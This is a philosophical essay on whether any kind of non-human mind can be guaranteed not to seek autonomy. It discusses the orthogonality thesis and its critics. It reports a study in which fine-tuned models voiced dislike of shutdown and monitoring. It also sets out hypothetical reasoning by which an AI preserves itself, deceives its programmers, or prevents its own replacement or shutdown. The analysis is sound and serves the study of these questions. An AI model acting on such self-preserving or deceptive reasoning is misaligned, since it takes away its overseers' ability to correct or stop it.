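# Whether non-human intelligences of different kinds can be relied on not to seek autonomy

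## What it means to seek autonomy, and what a guarantee would be

People disagree about whether a non-human intelligence, such as an advanced AI system, would stay under its makers' direction. A common view is that it would stay obedient because it lacks human drives. Others think that any mind will want to be free once it is intelligent enough. The question is debated in the philosophy of artificial intelligence and in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

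The first view usually rests on a contrast between evolution and engineering, as in the argument of the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that natural selection gave animals strong innate drives towards self-preservation, power and status, in a world where failing at a task could mean death. Other pressures shaped large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots: imitation of human writing, rewards for completing tasks, and commercial tests of which version keeps users coming back. Karpathy expects these pressures to produce habits that include a craving for users' approval and an urge to collect task rewards. He does not infer that the models will be obedient, and a system could have both habits without being so.

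Dan Bruiger argues for the second view in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018). He claims that a truly autonomous system would have its own values and needs, and that people could control it only as they control animals or one another. His argument depends little on how intelligent the system is. By "truly autonomous" he means a system that maintains, reproduces and defines itself as an organism does, so having its own purposes is almost part of the definition. He counts a program without those features as a tool, although he doubts that a tool could have all the abilities people hope for.

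### Permitted and unpermitted autonomy

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean *operational autonomy*, the ability to work without step-by-step supervision, as the creators have allowed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its example is an AI agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model, tools and capability at every level. At the lowest, the user plans the research and the agent summarises reports on demand. At the second, they edit a plan together and divide the work. At the third, the agent draws up the plan and consults the user, who can pause it but cannot take over.

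*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same point with two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for how much autonomy it is allowed. The first informs the second but doesn't determine it. But most evaluations of autonomy still rely on tests of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures.

*Autonomy-seeking* is acting, without permission, to reduce the creators' ability to direct, correct or stop the system, whatever the motive. Complaining about shutdown does not count, because it is only talk, and neither does carrying out a long unsupervised task that the creators approved. Still, the autonomy that people grant a system is connected to the autonomy it might seek. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) observes that higher levels of autonomy come only with less frequent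 or weaker oversight. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) objects to the most autonomous systems partly because people cede control to them, though this is different from a system taking control itself.

Policy documents often use the phrase "loss of control", which describes an outcome. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report's loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, for instance because they have learned to evade oversight. People could also lose control through an accident, without any system seeking autonomy, and a system could try to escape and fail.

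### Agents and goals

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions because of their expected effect on its goals. For example, a woman might want to be at her sister's wedding in another city. Being there is her *final goal*, something she pursues for its own sake. Catching the morning train is an *instrumental goal*, which she pursues because it helps with another goal. She will stop caring about the train if the wedding moves to her own street, but her desire to be at the wedding doesn't depend on the train timetable.

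A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which can be used to calculate what the agent prefers. Suppose the woman values seeing the whole ceremony at 10, arriving halfway through at 4 and missing it at 0. The train has a 90% chance of getting her there on time and otherwise does not run. The car is equally likely to get her there on time or halfway through. Weighting each value by its probability gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for the train and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 for the car, so she takes the train. A theorist writes these numbers down to describe her choices, and she need not have them in her head. Such numbers may describe a particular person or machine well or badly.

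The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. In that sense, the woman shows intelligence when she compares the train with the car, while her affection for her sister doesn't indicate whether she is intelligent.

### Four test cases

Feng and colleagues cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A thermostat meets this definition because it senses the temperature and switches a boiler on or off. It does not meet the narrower definition above, because it has one fixed response to each reading and compares nothing. If the switch jams and the heating stays on, the householder has lost some control because of a fault, not because the thermostat sought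 autonomy.

A guard dog that wriggles out of its collar to chase a cat is seeking autonomy, if we treat its owner as its creator. It has no permission, and it slips the collar because the collar is holding it back, which it can do without any idea of freedom. A dog whose lead snaps as it lunges is harder to classify. It would have lunged in the same way with no lead on, so the escape was an accident, though it may be just as dangerous to people nearby.

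An employee who resigns ends her employer's power to direct her, but the definition does not apply because she has the right to resign and the employer did not create her. An employee who secretly changed the administrator passwords so that no manager could revoke her access would come much closer to meeting it.

A program that copies itself because its author told it to has not sought autonomy, because it has permission. This is true even if the copies prove very hard to delete and the author regrets the instruction. The program does seek autonomy if it makes further copies, beyond its instructions, to survive deletion. It also does so if it follows a thief's order to move itself out of its creators' reach, because the thief cannot give permission on their behalf.

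### Where autonomy-seeking could come from

The dog did this because it wanted a cat. Other systems could do much the same thing for other reasons, and a remedy that addresses one reason may not address the others.

The simplest reason an agent might seek autonomy is that it values freedom from direction for its own sake, as the woman values being at the wedding. Bostrom notes that agents with human-like motives often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, but adds that designers could build an artificial agent that places no such value on survival at all.

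Such an agent might still have an instrumental reason to avoid interference, because a shutdown or a correction could keep it from reaching a future goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly universal instrumental goal among adults, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

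A system might also come to seek autonomy through imitation, since it learns from the writing of humans, who value their freedom. *Consciousness Cluster* reports a relevant experiment in which researchers took GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious, and trained it further on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious while still identifying as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences absent from those examples. The retrained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having its reasoning monitored and a wish for more independence. Two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less.

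The training may have made the model more human-like, and humans value survival and autonomy, but that explanation is incomplete. The model still called itself an AI, and a separate model trained to claim to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently. Role-play may account for some of the effect, because the shifts were much stronger when the researchers only told an unmodified GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious.

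The reported behaviour was not autonomy-seeking by the definition above. The models acted on the new preferences only when the researchers prompted them to. When a simulated user invited GPT-4.1 to contribute to a proposal on monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring, but openly and with permission. It also stayed helpful on tasks it said it disliked. However, "helpful" may cover several things. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), a study of models trained on text about autonomy and self-preservation, measures components of cooperative behaviour separately, such as accuracy when a user pushes an opinion, and finds that they diverge in different ways in different models.

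Selection can favour systems that persist even if none of them wants to. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a program, and ten have a fault that makes the delete command fail. If the company tries to delete every copy, only those ten survive. A fault is not an action, so they are like the jammed thermostat, but the same deletion would also spare a program that moved itself elsewhere before the command arrived. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection will give AI systems instinctive drives for self-preservation and dominance. *The Selfish Machine* replies that selection becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, and that AI development looks more like domestication. This is a good reply where people do select for docility, but a weaker one where they select for something else, and even domesticated animals such as guard dogs sometimes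 get loose.

These sources can overlap, because desire and instrumental reasoning describe how a motive works in an agent, while imitation and selection describe how the agent came to have it. For example, selection gave animals a final desire to survive. The view that a non-human mind will stay obedient because it lacks human drives applies to inherited desires, but a mind without those drives could still have an instrumental reason to seek autonomy.

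### The space of possible minds

Bostrom asks readers to picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small, fairly tight cluster. He writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have nearly identical brains, and that they seem very different only because people are used to comparing humans with other humans. To show how easily people attribute human motives to other minds, he borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 discussed old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently assumed, without asking why, that a giant insect would find her attractive.

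Bostrom would not be surprised to find that an alien cared about food, injury or its offspring, because aliens would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea of such a space to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. He treats every mind as a piece of software and argues on that basis that the number of possible minds is infinite. The space is still partly a metaphor, because there is no agreed way to measure distance in it. A language model, for example, is far from a human being in how it is built but much closer in how it converses. We also can't infer from the size of the space which minds people will build.

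A *kind of mind* is a class of intelligences that share an origin and a structure. The main kinds in this debate are evolved animals (including any extraterrestrials), brain emulations (computer copies of particular brains), agents whose designers program in an explicit goal, systems that learn from reward alone, and language models trained on human text. "Artificial intelligence" covers the last four and is too broad to count as one kind.

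### Some, most and none

Three claims about a kind of mind are easily confused: that some minds of that kind would not seek autonomy, that most would not, and that none would. A single obedient example establishes the first. The second requires a fair sample and a decision about whether to count all possible designs or only those people build, because what is true of most possible designs may not be true of most built ones. Only the third is a *guarantee*, meaning an assurance that holds in every case within stated assumptions. One counterexample disproves the guarantee without disproving the other two claims.

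The difference between "most" and "none" matters in practice. If each of 10,000 independent systems has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeking autonomy, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. Copies of a single AI model are not independent, so this calculation does not apply to them. They may all behave well, or all fail in the same situation.

The obedience view fails as a claim about every non-human mind, because the dog is a counterexample. Its defenders have to limit it to minds that did not evolve. They could limit it further, to "machines built to obey", which would make it true by definition, but it would then be hard to know whether a given system is such a machine. Bruiger's advice runs into this problem. He would restrict technology to tools that neither modify nor reproduce themselves, because there is no guarantee that a programmer could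 override an AI that can reprogram itself. But he also thinks that neural networks already fall ambiguously between tool and agent, because nobody can fully track how they work. A guarantee can also rest on what a system is unable to do. A pocket calculator cannot copy itself to another machine, whatever motives it might have, but that guarantee does not extend to a system with an internet connection.

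We cannot hope to inspect every possible mind, because there are more than 10^300 different programs even among those only 1,000 bits long. However, Bostrom lists three grounds for predicting the motives of a mind that nobody has built yet. First, its designers may know its goal, if they succeeded in giving it the one they intended. Second, a brain emulation may inherit the motives of the person it copies, although the copying could corrupt them, and people tend to value their freedom anyway. Third, many different agents would share certain instrumental reasons, and those are mostly reasons to expect resistance.

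A guarantee would require a feature that every mind of the kind has and that rules out seeking autonomy. Intelligence is the obvious feature to examine first, because on the second popular view it is enough to produce a wish for freedom. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone neither ensures such a wish nor rules it out.

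## The thesis that intelligence does not determine goals

The usual wording of the orthogonality thesis comes from Bostrom: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, as on an ordinary graph, where a point's height doesn't limit how far left or right it can be. Each point on Bostrom's graph is a possible agent. The graph is only an analogy, since nobody has a way to order goals along a line.

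Intelligence here still has Bostrom's narrow meaning of skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. Someone with that skill can apply it to very different goals. A chess master who wants to lose to her nephew without him noticing uses the same skill she relies on to win tournaments.

This definition leaves out much of what people mean by being reasonable. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis requires only that the man could still plan flawlessly for what he wants. He treats moral truths the same way, although some philosophers think that a mind intelligent enough to grasp them would have to act on them.

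### Goals that do not fit

Bostrom himself lists some exceptions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a very complex goal. A goal also has to be connected to the way an agent makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong writes, "The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false." He argues instead that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, with two exceptions. The first is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, including indirect ones such as impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient. The second is goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. He argues only about high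 intelligence because any agent can be made less intelligent.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* also links ability to complexity, with more capable agents forming or pursuing more complex goals. Bostrom called the constraints on pairing intelligence with goals "weak" in 2012 and dropped the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that they still exclude indefinitely large regions of the graph of the two, which would make the thesis false if read strictly. These gaps exist, but the memory limit matters less as intelligence rises, and goals about being directed or being free are not especially complicated, since human brains can hold both.

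Bostrom's remaining caveat is that it may be hard to give a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than any human) a particular goal, including a goal that respects human beings, even if nearly every combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible. He expects that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values.

### Hume, and what happens if he was wrong

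The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A man who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry. Bostrom uses this theory to answer the possible objection that enough intelligence would produce certain beliefs, which would produce certain motives. For instance, a very intelligent machine might conclude that servitude is degrading. On Hume's theory, it could still carry on serving, because that belief would not move it to stop unless it also wanted not to be degraded.

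Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, but Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true without it. First, beliefs may be able to motivate action on their own, but a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them. A machine would then have some motivation to seek freedom but a stronger desire to do its job. Second, certain beliefs may motivate anyone who holds them, but a mind could reach any level of intelligence without acquiring them. Third, engineers might be able to build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and make it pursue any goal they chose.

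Any one of these would be enough for the thesis to hold, so an opponent has to do more than refute Hume. But Bostrom offers them as possibilities and does not show that any is actual.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, makes a related argument that does not rely on the theory of motivation. Suppose an alien credibly offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. They would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, because the number of paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, so there is no obvious reason it would be worse at answering them.

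One objection is that similar reasoning would show that there could be brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. The article concedes that this objection works against the crudest argument for the thesis, which is that the space of minds is so large it must contain almost everything. The objection works less well against the paperclip argument. A mind that believes false arithmetic will make mistakes in its plans, whatever it wants, whereas a mind that prefers paperclips to people can predict the world as accurately as any other.

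### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe, which is a stronger claim than that they are conceivable. He also argues that if people could build human-level AI at all, they could build it with almost any goal, and that the same is true of AI above human level.

He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer connects to it. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine a similarly powerful agent with a goal G trying to design a machine that could run in our world and would pursue G as well as possible. If it could succeed, a real-world agent with goal G is possible, even though the imagined agent is not.

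Anyone who denies this thesis must believe that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world agent could have. According to Armstrong, this implies that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build an efficient agent with goal G, however much it wanted to, and could not achieve G by its own efforts either. It also implies that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce an intelligent being that pursued G. This is hard to believe about most goals, and certainly about obeying one's makers or escaping them.

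The second step is easiest for designs with an explicit utility function, since a programmer could replace one function with another. For other designs, Armstrong notes that human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and assumes that if people can build a human-level AI, they can give it any goal that some human has had. To extend this to other goals, he imagines a person with a gun to his head, who will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands without becoming less intelligent. A program could similarly combine a simple monitor that measures progress towards G with a human-level AI whose overriding goal is to avoid the monitor's punishments.

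The combined program would count as having goal G by Armstrong's informal test, which is whether a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. But it is a poor example of a mind content to be directed, because the threatened part would have strong reason to disable the monitor if it could. Armstrong suggests that this part might adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors, though that is a guess about how one sort of mind would respond.

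Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the third step, because whatever process produces a superhuman AI might be able to give it only some goals. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. *Convergence* would mean that every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a small set of goals. *Incompleteness* is the weaker possibility that large categories of goals are out of reach.

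He argues against convergence on the grounds that it would have to happen even if designers knew about it and were trying to prevent it. He also argues that anyone who rejects the thesis has to deny that people could build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions. People with an oracle could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for G. In another construction, a committee of human-level AIs devoted to G checks everything that a superintelligence does. Anyone who rejects the thesis must hold that the superintelligence could always fool the committee.

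These arguments are good against convergence, but Armstrong admits they are weaker against incompleteness, which is all an opponent needs to show. They are also less helpful on autonomy than on goals in general, because an oracle that answers truthfully whenever people ask is already an obedient superintelligence. The committee argument fails, as he says, if the AI can trick any group of human-level minds. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it.

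### Weak and strong versions

Writers have distinguished "weak" from "strong" orthogonality in two ways. Arbital's distinction concerns difficulty. In the weak form, for any achievable goal, there is some possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, that agent need not be complicated, inefficient or unable to understand its own workings, and the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. A goal such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even would still be impossible.

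The strong form matters more to a developer. If only the weak form were true, the minds content to be directed might all be slow or fragile, and nobody would use them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a similar doubt, according to Arbital. He gives significant probability, though it is not his main expectation, to the possibility that only some goals remain stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. These might be goals about the system's own sensory data, which are easier to supervise, and might not include human-friendly goals.

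Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in every environment. The weak version is that, for more or less any such pair, there is at least one environment where the two are compatible. They accept the weak version and offer counterexamples to the strong one.

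The main example is a machine that wants only paperclips and has just reached human-level intelligence. It realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, and lets them see the change.

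Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a 10% chance of being left running if it keeps its goal, and would then make 1,000 paperclips. If it changes its goal, it has a 90% chance but would make only 500, because it would spend half its effort on the programmers. By its old standard, keeping the goal is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 expected paperclips and changing it is worth 0.9 × 500 = 450, so it would change the goal. A less intelligent machine might not have seen that its promise was worthless, and so might have kept its old goal. The goal the machine ends up with therefore depends on how intelligent it is.

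The example requires that the change serves the old goal, that the machine cares how others treat it, and that others can at least partly observe what it wants. Miller and colleagues accept the full thesis for an AI so powerful that it can ignore everyone else. At the other extreme, they expect that if many equally matched AIs are barely surviving, whatever goal best influences rivals will replace nearly all the original goals.

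This is a convincing objection to the idea that goals and intelligence never affect each other. It does not show that intelligence makes a machine considerate, because the machine changed its goal only when it was under threat and others could inspect it. Miller and colleagues point out that the machine would have done even better by deceiving the programmers into thinking it had changed.

### What follows for autonomy

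Suppose the thesis is true with Armstrong's restrictions, and consider two final goals: to remain under one's creators' direction, and to be free of it. Neither goal refers to the agent's intelligence. Both are simple enough for a human mind, since some people take vows of obedience and others give up good salaries to escape a boss. If neither goal is an exception to the thesis, a mind could have either one at any level of intelligence high enough to understand them.

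If all we know about a mind is how intelligent it is, we can't guarantee that it will obey or that it will rebel, because it could be either contented or discontented. Tarsney (2025) makes the same point about training in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, writing that success in producing a very capable system "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals". His examples of possible goals include an intrinsic aversion to power.

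The thesis allows exceptions because it covers "more or less any goal", so an opponent could accept it and still insist that no superintelligence would be content to take orders. Answering that objection requires particular cases. We have good ones at human level, but only constructions such as Armstrong's above it.

Wanting autonomy also requires some minimum level of intelligence. A thermostat cannot want to be free of direction, and a dog probably can't either, at least in those terms, though it can still slip its collar to chase a cat. Likewise, an agent whose only final goal is to count sand has no view about being directed, but it might still resist interruption so that it can keep counting.

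The belief that any sufficiently intelligent being will want to be free is therefore incompatible with the thesis, unless a wish to be directed is one of the exceptions. People who believe that machines will stay obedient can accept the thesis and reply that their claim is about machines rather than intelligence.

### From levels of intelligence to kinds of mind

The thesis does not answer that reply, because it concerns the whole space of possible minds. Arbital's article says that this space need only contain at least one suitable agent, and that some designs may be unable to have particular goals. The thesis could be true even if every possible language model were content, as long as some equally intelligent mind, such as an evolved alien, were not.

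To conclude that a kind of mind offers no guarantee against seeking autonomy, we also need the premise that the structure shared by minds of that kind does not determine their goals, at least their goals about being directed by others. The premise covers only shared structure, because a mind's complete structure, down to the last connection, presumably does determine what it wants. But a class of minds identical in every detail would be too narrow to be much use.

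The premise is most secure for agents with a programmed goal, because the rest of the program can stay the same when the goal changes. It is also plausible for neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) used the same simple network design for two artificial sorting tasks, training up to 1,000 networks on one task each. Other programs were then trained to identify a network's task from its weights alone, and they failed. This result is at most suggestive about larger systems, because the networks were tiny and linear, and sorting points into two groups barely counts as a goal.

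The premise fails in several cases. AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, can pursue only goals defined by its sensory input, such as maximizing a reward signal. It could not easily be adjusted to pursue the goal of creating diamonds in the world. Faithful emulations of one person would share that person's motives. The premise also fails for any kind of intelligence defined by its goals, such as the "machines built to obey" in the previous section.

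Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis fails for both organisms and language models. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and natural selection has given it preferences throughout its body that serve this end. A language model has no such need. It learns to predict plausible next words from text written by people with values, so it absorbs their values along with their knowledge. Heylighen argues that a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

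Heylighen adds that no intelligence could function with its knowledge and values kept apart. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible 500-word answers, far too many to score against a utility function. A mind therefore needs values at every step to select what is worth considering. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

The claim about organisms is more convincing, but even there "fix" is too strong, since some people willingly obey and some die for a cause. The calculation shows that no agent can check every option, but an agent can learn shortcuts for many different goals. The people whom the alien pays for paperclips would not examine every possible plan either. Heylighen could reply that they can already judge what is relevant by using ordinary values built up over a lifetime. That would show that an intelligent mind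 needs many values, but not that those values must be human.

Heylighen gives a reason to expect language models to have conventional values by default, but defaults can change. Human writing contains a great deal of praise for freedom, and in the GPT-4.1 experiment from the previous section, a little further training shifted the model's stated preferences about shutdown and monitoring without changing its basic design. This counts against the idea that a language model's design determines its attitude to being directed.

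### Why the thesis gives no probabilities

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so we can't use it to infer what proportion of minds would seek autonomy. If people built 1,000 systems at the same level of intelligence, the thesis would be compatible with all of them seeking autonomy, with none doing so, and with any number in between.

Armstrong's arguments are about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. They leave open whether the two will be correlated in practice, and he expects designers to aim at a narrow range of goals. If nearly everyone who builds an intelligent system tries to make it cooperative and succeeds, intelligent systems will mostly be cooperative and the thesis will still be true. The word "orthogonal" obscures this, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's weaker wording, that high intelligence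 puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, can be misread the same way.

Even if very few possible goals are compatible with accepting direction, it does not follow that a new mind will almost certainly have one of the others. That inference treats building an AI as drawing a goal at random. Tarsney shows that anyone discussing what "most" goals would lead an agent to do must first choose a probability distribution over utility functions. To represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, he chooses one that favours no outcome over any other and rules out no utility function in advance. But developers are not completely ignorant of the goals they are trying to instil.

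An estimate for real systems would need evidence about how they acquire their motives, how often that process goes wrong, and whether their goals change as they become more capable. If minds tended to revise their goals in a particular direction as they became more intelligent, a mind's intelligence would be evidence about what it wants, even though exceptions would be possible.

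## Whether greater intelligence changes what a mind wants

Critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that a mind's goals would change as it became more intelligent, but they disagree about what those goals would become. Some expect the mind to become moral, and others expect it to choose its own goals. Others expect language models to keep the ordinary values found in human writing, or expect competition to favour minds that want more intelligence. Each outcome would also affect how willing the mind was to accept direction.

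### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

People often assume that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also behave better. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung examines two arguments for this view.

One argument is that reasoning well about ethics requires much the same abilities as reasoning well about anything else. In a summary for general readers, Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. The philosopher Peter Railton, drawing on evidence about psychopaths, suggests that sensitivity to moral considerations may be hard to remove from a mind without damaging its other abilities. On this view, a superintelligence would be superb at moral reasoning, so it should realise that filling the world with paperclips is not a worthwhile goal.

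Dung accepts that it might realise this. He replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and that a mind could be the world's best at answering "What ought I to do?" without caring about the answer. His summary uses the example of a footballer who wants her team to win. If she stopped wanting that, she might join the other side and make her team less likely to win, so by her present standard changing would be a mistake. A machine that wanted only paperclips could write excellent papers on ethics and have just as little reason to change its goal.

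People do change their goals, though, and Dung has two answers to this objection. First, the human equivalent of a final goal may be a basic drive, such as the drive for food or oxygen, which people don't revise. A hunger striker overrides the drive to eat but still has it. Second, intelligence and goals may be tied together in humans but not in machines.

The other argument is meant to supply the missing motive. It assumes that objective moral truths exist (moral realism) and that they can be known. It also assumes *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. If a man says he ought to visit his sick aunt but feels no inclination at all to go, an internalist would say he hasn't really made the judgement. If these assumptions are true, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and therefore be motivated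 to act on them.

Each assumption has many supporters, but fewer philosophers accept all of them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, on which the motivation can be outweighed or exists only in people who are psychologically normal, which a superintelligence might not be.

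Dung thinks the argument fails even on the strong version, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists usually accept that there could be an amoralist who gives other people excellent ethical advice but feels no pull to follow it herself. They claim only that her "ought" is not sincere, much as an atheist might call a food "forbidden" to report somebody else's rule. Likewise, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Internalism would imply that the machine had not made a genuine moral judgement, but it would not rule out such a machine.

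I see no easy way for the internalist to avoid this problem. She could say that a mind without genuine moral judgements lacks some knowledge and so is not a superintelligence. But that would make being moral part of the definition of superintelligence, and we would need to know how a very capable machine would behave before we could tell whether it qualified.

Even if the argument succeeded, a moral machine might seek autonomy for moral reasons. It would probably follow decent orders from decent makers. It might openly refuse to help them build a weapon, which would still leave them able to retrain it or switch it off. But if it expected them to replace it with a system that would build the weapon, it might believe it had a duty to prevent the replacement.

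### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise how the standard argument that AI threatens human survival uses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. As they reconstruct it, the argument combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They claim that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. This would be like arguing that because bats can fly and a cricketer carries a bat, the cricketer carries something that can fly.

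An AI that escaped human control would need *general intelligence*, which means matching or exceeding humans in every relevant mental ability. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. General intelligence includes the ability to reason about ethics and about which goals are worth having. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. In the usual stories, the machine can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but it never considers that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

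The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the machine could consider any thought a human can, but intelligence also helps a mind reject false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about Go, "better" means "leading to more wins". If keeping a promise and breaking it would lead to the same number of wins, the machine would be right to deny that keeping it is better.

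Häggström also considers whether the machine would revise its final goal after thinking about it. He expects that it would sometimes reflect on the goal, though how often may depend on its design. It would have to judge any alternative by its current goal, because it has no other standard. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its own. The exceptions involve bargains and threats, as when the machine in Miller and colleagues' example changed its goal so that its programmers would leave it running.

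This reasoning takes the machine's own goal as the measure of what is better. Häggström admits that this would be wrong if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then have to act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't work out that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits some circularity here, since the answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

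Häggström's reply overcomes the charge that the risk argument is ambiguous, because a machine with enough instrumental intelligence could be dangerous whatever we call it. The reply is weaker as a prediction about the machines people will build. He suggests that humans revise their goals partly because they have no clear idea of what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all. A machine that acquired its motives through training, rather than from a written goal, could be in the same position. If so, his argument about standards of comparison gives little reason to expect its goals to stay the same.

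If Müller and Cannon are right, one argument for expecting disaster is invalid, but its conclusion could still be true. A machine that can reconsider its goal of making paperclips can also reconsider its goal of obeying people. It might discover an objective morality that is bad for us. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on this possibility. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to convert matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would also have a moral reason to prevent anyone from switching it off before it had done so.

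### Minds that set their own goals

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues against the claim that a rational agent keeps its final goal. He borrows Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy as giving oneself the law, and calls an agent fully autonomous if it decides its final goal for itself. This differs from seeking autonomy, since a fully autonomous machine might decide to obey its makers for ever, and a paperclip maximiser might escape from its makers without ever questioning its goal.

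Like Häggström, Totschnig's opponents reason that an agent would judge any new goal by its current one. When a woman leaves politics to devote herself to her family, they say that her mind was a muddle of instincts and social influences and that politics was never truly her final goal. Totschnig thinks this is sometimes correct, but that in other cases the person has changed her mind about where value comes from. He thinks a machine that understood the world as broadly as she does could do the same.

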